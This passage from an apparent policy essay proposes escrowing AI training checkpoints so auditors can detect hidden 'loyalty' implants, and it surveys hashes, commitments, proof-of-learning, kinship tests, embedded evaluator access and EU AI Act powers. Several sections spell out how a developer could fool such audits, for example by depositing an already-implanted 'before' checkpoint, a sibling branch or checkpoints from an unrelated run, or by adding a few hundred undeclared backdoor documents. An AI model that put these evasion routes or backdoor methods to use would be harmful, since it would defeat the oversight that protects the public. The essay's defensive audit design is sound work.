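The developer could deposit the checkpoints themselves or just a hash of each one. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the custodian has the hash, an auditor can hash the developer's file years later and compare the two to see whether the file has changed.

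Checking checkpoints against hashes is routine. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that spread reinforcement learning over computers around the world, each worker hashed every checkpoint it downloaded and discarded the file if the hash didn't match the one from the training computers.

A plain hash lets anyone who obtains a leaked checkpoint confirm that it is genuine. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the model, and binding, so that the developer cannot later present a different model as the one it committed to.

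If the developer deposits only hashes, it still has the only copy of the weights. If it then deletes a checkpoint, or says that a disk failed, the auditor has a 32-byte hash but no checkpoint to compare the model with. Depositing the full weights prevents this but takes far more storage. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one checkpoint takes 2 terabytes and 100 take 200 terabytes.

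Those figures leave out the optimizer state, which the developer needs to resume training exactly. For every parameter, a common setup stores two running values and a more precise copy of the weight, at four bytes each. This adds 12 terabytes per checkpoint. The last column shows the storage needed to keep every step's checkpoint in a run of 100,000 steps (an invented number).

| Deposit | One checkpoint | 100 checkpoints | Every step |
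|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 32 bytes | 3,200 bytes | 3.2 megabytes |
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 200 terabytes | 200,000 terabytes |
| Weights and optimizer state | 14 terabytes | 1,400 terabytes | 1.4 million terabytes |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 100 sets of weights would cost $4,000 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of training. A full record of every step would cost $28 million a month. Banerjee and Aarne expect major storage bottlenecks from this kind of record, an audit trail that could include the weights, gradients, optimizer state and training data at each step. An auditor needs much less to date a preference, since 100 evenly spaced checkpoints would show roughly when it appeared. If the checkpoints include the optimizer state, the auditor can resume training from the nearest one to narrow the date further.

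### Why an unchanged file can still mislead

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer deposited it, but not that the model is free of hidden preferences. Deposited checkpoints also don't help auditors find a preference implanted before the earliest of them was saved.

The hash also doesn't show that the file comes from the training run that produced the released model. If an auditor plans to compare the models before and after the last step of post-training, a developer could secretly add a loyalty before that step and deposit the resulting model as the "before" checkpoint. Every hash would match, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the loyalty because both models would have it. The developer could also deposit checkpoints from an unrelated run to hide the loyalty among thousands of other differences.

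*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers a similar case, in which customers pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and the provider computes the hashes itself. It proposes that the provider publish the base model's hash before any contract, then commit to neighbouring blocks of the computation together, so that a false hash for one block conflicts with the blocks around it. The published hash commits the provider to one base model, but that model could already be biased.

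Alternatively, secure hardware could compute the hashes. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how such an environment could hash a model's weights during training, evaluation and deployment to confirm that they are the same. In June 2025 the paper estimated that this was one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

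### Rerunning parts of the training

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks the path between checkpoints directly. The developer provides a transcript containing its training data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. A verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, repeats the training from the first, and compares the result with the second. The two never match exactly, because calculations on real hardware vary slightly, so the verifier measures

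error = |W(rerun) − W(claimed)| / average distance travelled

where the distance travelled is how far the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the two versions. If the weights moved by 10 units and the rerun ends 0.2 units away from the claimed checkpoint, the error is 0.02. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes weaknesses in the original proof-of-learning scheme. A cheat can choose a "random" starting point already close to the finished model, or craft or reorder training data so that each step moves the weights wherever they want. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop people from claiming ownership of a model they hadn't trained, so it only had to resist cheats with less computing power than the original run used, but a developer hiding an implant may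 have more than that.

Choi and colleagues make the developer commit to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Checkpoint escrow would also help, because a developer that deposits its starting weights on the first day of training can't choose them to suit the finished model, which doesn't exist yet.

They also add a cheap test that the verifier can run on every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well. For a text d and weights W, they define

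memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In tests on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorisation of a text was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. If the developer invents a checkpoint or skips much of the declared data, the peak will be missing. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

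These checks are worst at finding the kind of change an implant makes. The memorisation test examines text the developer has declared, so a model trained on all of it plus a few hundred secret documents should pass. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the true one in only a few data points. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor.

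Rerunning randomly chosen segments can also miss tampering confined to a small part of the run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into a single one that commits the trainer to all of them. Random numbers generated afterwards determine which segments the verifier reruns. If the verifier reruns 10 of 1,000 segments, it has about a 97% chance of detecting tampering that affects 300 segments, but only a 1% chance if the tampering affects one.

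*SciCheck* saves storage by letting the trainer delete checkpoints not selected in the draw. This works for checking a run as it happens, but an auditor who becomes suspicious two years later would find most of the possible reference checkpoints gone.

With a full set of deposited checkpoints, the auditor can use changes in scores to choose which segments to rerun, rather than picking them at random. If the score for one company jumps between two checkpoints, the auditor can rerun just that segment on the data in the developer's record, using a thousandth of the compute needed for the whole run. If the score jumps again, the declared data is probably the cause. If it doesn't, even after several reruns, the developer probably trained on something it didn't declare. No published experiment seems to have combined the two methods in this way.

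Proof-of-learning remains a research topic. Choi and colleagues do not claim that their tests are provably secure, and they assume that the verifier can see the developer's weights and data. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent scheme that also checks randomly chosen intervals, depends on most verifiers being honest and on the developer keeping its evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists proof-of-learning as research still to be done. Of the four levels of assurance it proposes for audits of AI companies, only the highest aims to detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, including fairly small hidden training runs.

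### Tying the transcript to the chips

A developer could keep a flawless transcript of one run and release a model from another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes monitoring the chips to prevent this. Software built into each chip would occasionally save the piece of the network in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and for every saved piece, the developer would have to produce a matching transcript, identified by its hash. The two sides would then securely check that retraining from the transcript produces the saved weights.

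Shavit's proposal is meant to let governments verify that developers follow rules on large training runs, and the developer would store the transcripts. Shavit presents the proposal as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The system also would not cover small training runs, which matters for entity implants because some of the loyal models described earlier needed only a small adapter.

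### Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor can also check, without rerunning any training, whether a deposited checkpoint is related to the released model. The units within a network's layer have no natural order, so renumbering them (and their connections) leaves the model's answers unchanged. Models trained from different random starting points will therefore have unrelated numberings, while a model's descendant normally keeps its numbering. For each unit in the checkpoint, the auditor finds the most similar unit in the released model and checks whether it has the same number. In a layer of 10,000 units, two unrelated models would have about one such match by chance. If they have 9,000, the models almost certainly have a common origin. A developer could renumber the units to hide this, but the auditor can search for the numbering that best aligns the two models.

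A kinship test would expose checkpoints from an unrelated run, but it can't distinguish an ancestor from a sibling. If the developer split its run into two branches, deposited checkpoints from one and released the other, the two would still look related. A clean sibling would make a good reference. The substitution is harmful if the sibling has the same loyalty as the released model, and a kinship test can't rule that out. Choi and colleagues' standard checks include plotting how far the weights moved between successive deposits, which might reveal a suspicious jump where the branches split.

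Such tests work best with both sets of weights, which a developer may not want to share. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* suggests that future verification could rely on publishing a fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that the developer calculated the fingerprint correctly from the real weights, without revealing the weights themselves.

### What outsiders can see now

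Outsiders have tested intermediate checkpoints for several years. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it told the Future of Life Institute that assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the launch candidates. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints, according to its *Scheming research* page. These tests took place before launch and did not leave the testers with an archive of checkpoints.

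In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that the six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. It is unclear whether this includes saved checkpoints. Anthropic's earlier *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, but that there were no standards yet for what they should see.

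OpenAI was more explicit in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which list model checkpoints among the resources assessors may receive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot.

| Assessor and developer | Access to intermediate checkpoints | Subject |
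|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear | Risk assessment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected training checkpoints | Whether models subvert their developer's control |
| METR at OpenAI | A sample from the largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not mentioned; access to a handful of models | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
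| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear; monitors training runs | Model internals |

Apollo Research and METR could use the checkpoints they can access to look for an entity implant, but neither has agreed to study that. METR's sample also comes from reinforcement learning, so it would not reveal a preference from pretraining. The access is also temporary, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay. Neither company appears to let an outsider keep a copy, or even a list of hashes, for a later audit.

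### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some power to compel developers to cooperate. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check that the developer is complying. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

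These articles don't mention training checkpoints. The Commission could argue that "technical means" covers the weights of a checkpoint the developer still has, but a right to request access doesn't oblige the developer to have kept anything. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer might claim that this exclusion covers its intermediate checkpoints. An escrow requirement would probably need an explicit rule on what to keep and for how long.

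### Objections and possible safeguards

The most serious objection is that the checkpoints could be stolen. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished model, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. Shavit points out that once weights leak, anyone can keep copying them without being detected.

One safeguard is to keep the checkpoints in the developer's building, on drives that nobody can overwrite, in a room that neither the developer nor the custodian can open alone. The custodian would keep hashes of the checkpoints elsewhere. The developer might still destroy the drives, but it could not alter the checkpoints unnoticed.

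Another option is for an outside custodian to store an encrypted copy of the checkpoint, with the key split among several organisations. For example, five organisations could each hold a share, with any three able to recover the key. The key can be the value of a secret quadratic curve at zero, with each organisation holding one other point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, while two reveal nothing about the key. A thief would therefore need the encrypted file and three shares, and no two organisations could open the deposit or stop the other three from opening it. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), a paper on financial trading, proposes a similar arrangement in which a committee holds the keys to a model's weights, reruns a disputed decision and signs the result. The custodian should also check each deposit before it is encrypted, because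 a developer could otherwise submit a meaningless file.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the auditor's findings may depend on them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing results on internal-only models. Intermediate checkpoints are almost all internal, so the same rule in an escrow agreement could stop an auditor from publishing the comparison. But an auditor could report that a model favours a particular company without revealing how the developer trained it, and the agreement could guarantee the auditor's right to publish that finding.

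The cost of storage is a weaker objection. Secure rooms and staff would cost more than the drives, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures slow development enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Saving checkpoints is already normal practice, so most of the extra work would be recording and sealing them.

The custodian may also be too close to the developer. Gyges (2026) makes this criticism of METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. According to IT之家, METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their staff, but this doesn't remove the social ties or give METR any power of its own.

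Splitting the key among organisations in different countries would make capture harder. A captured custodian could still warn the developer before a supposedly random deposit, so a public source of random numbers should set the timing. Publishing the commitments would prevent a custodian from quietly replacing them. A developer could start publishing commitments now without giving anyone its weights, but they would be useful later only if it also kept the files.
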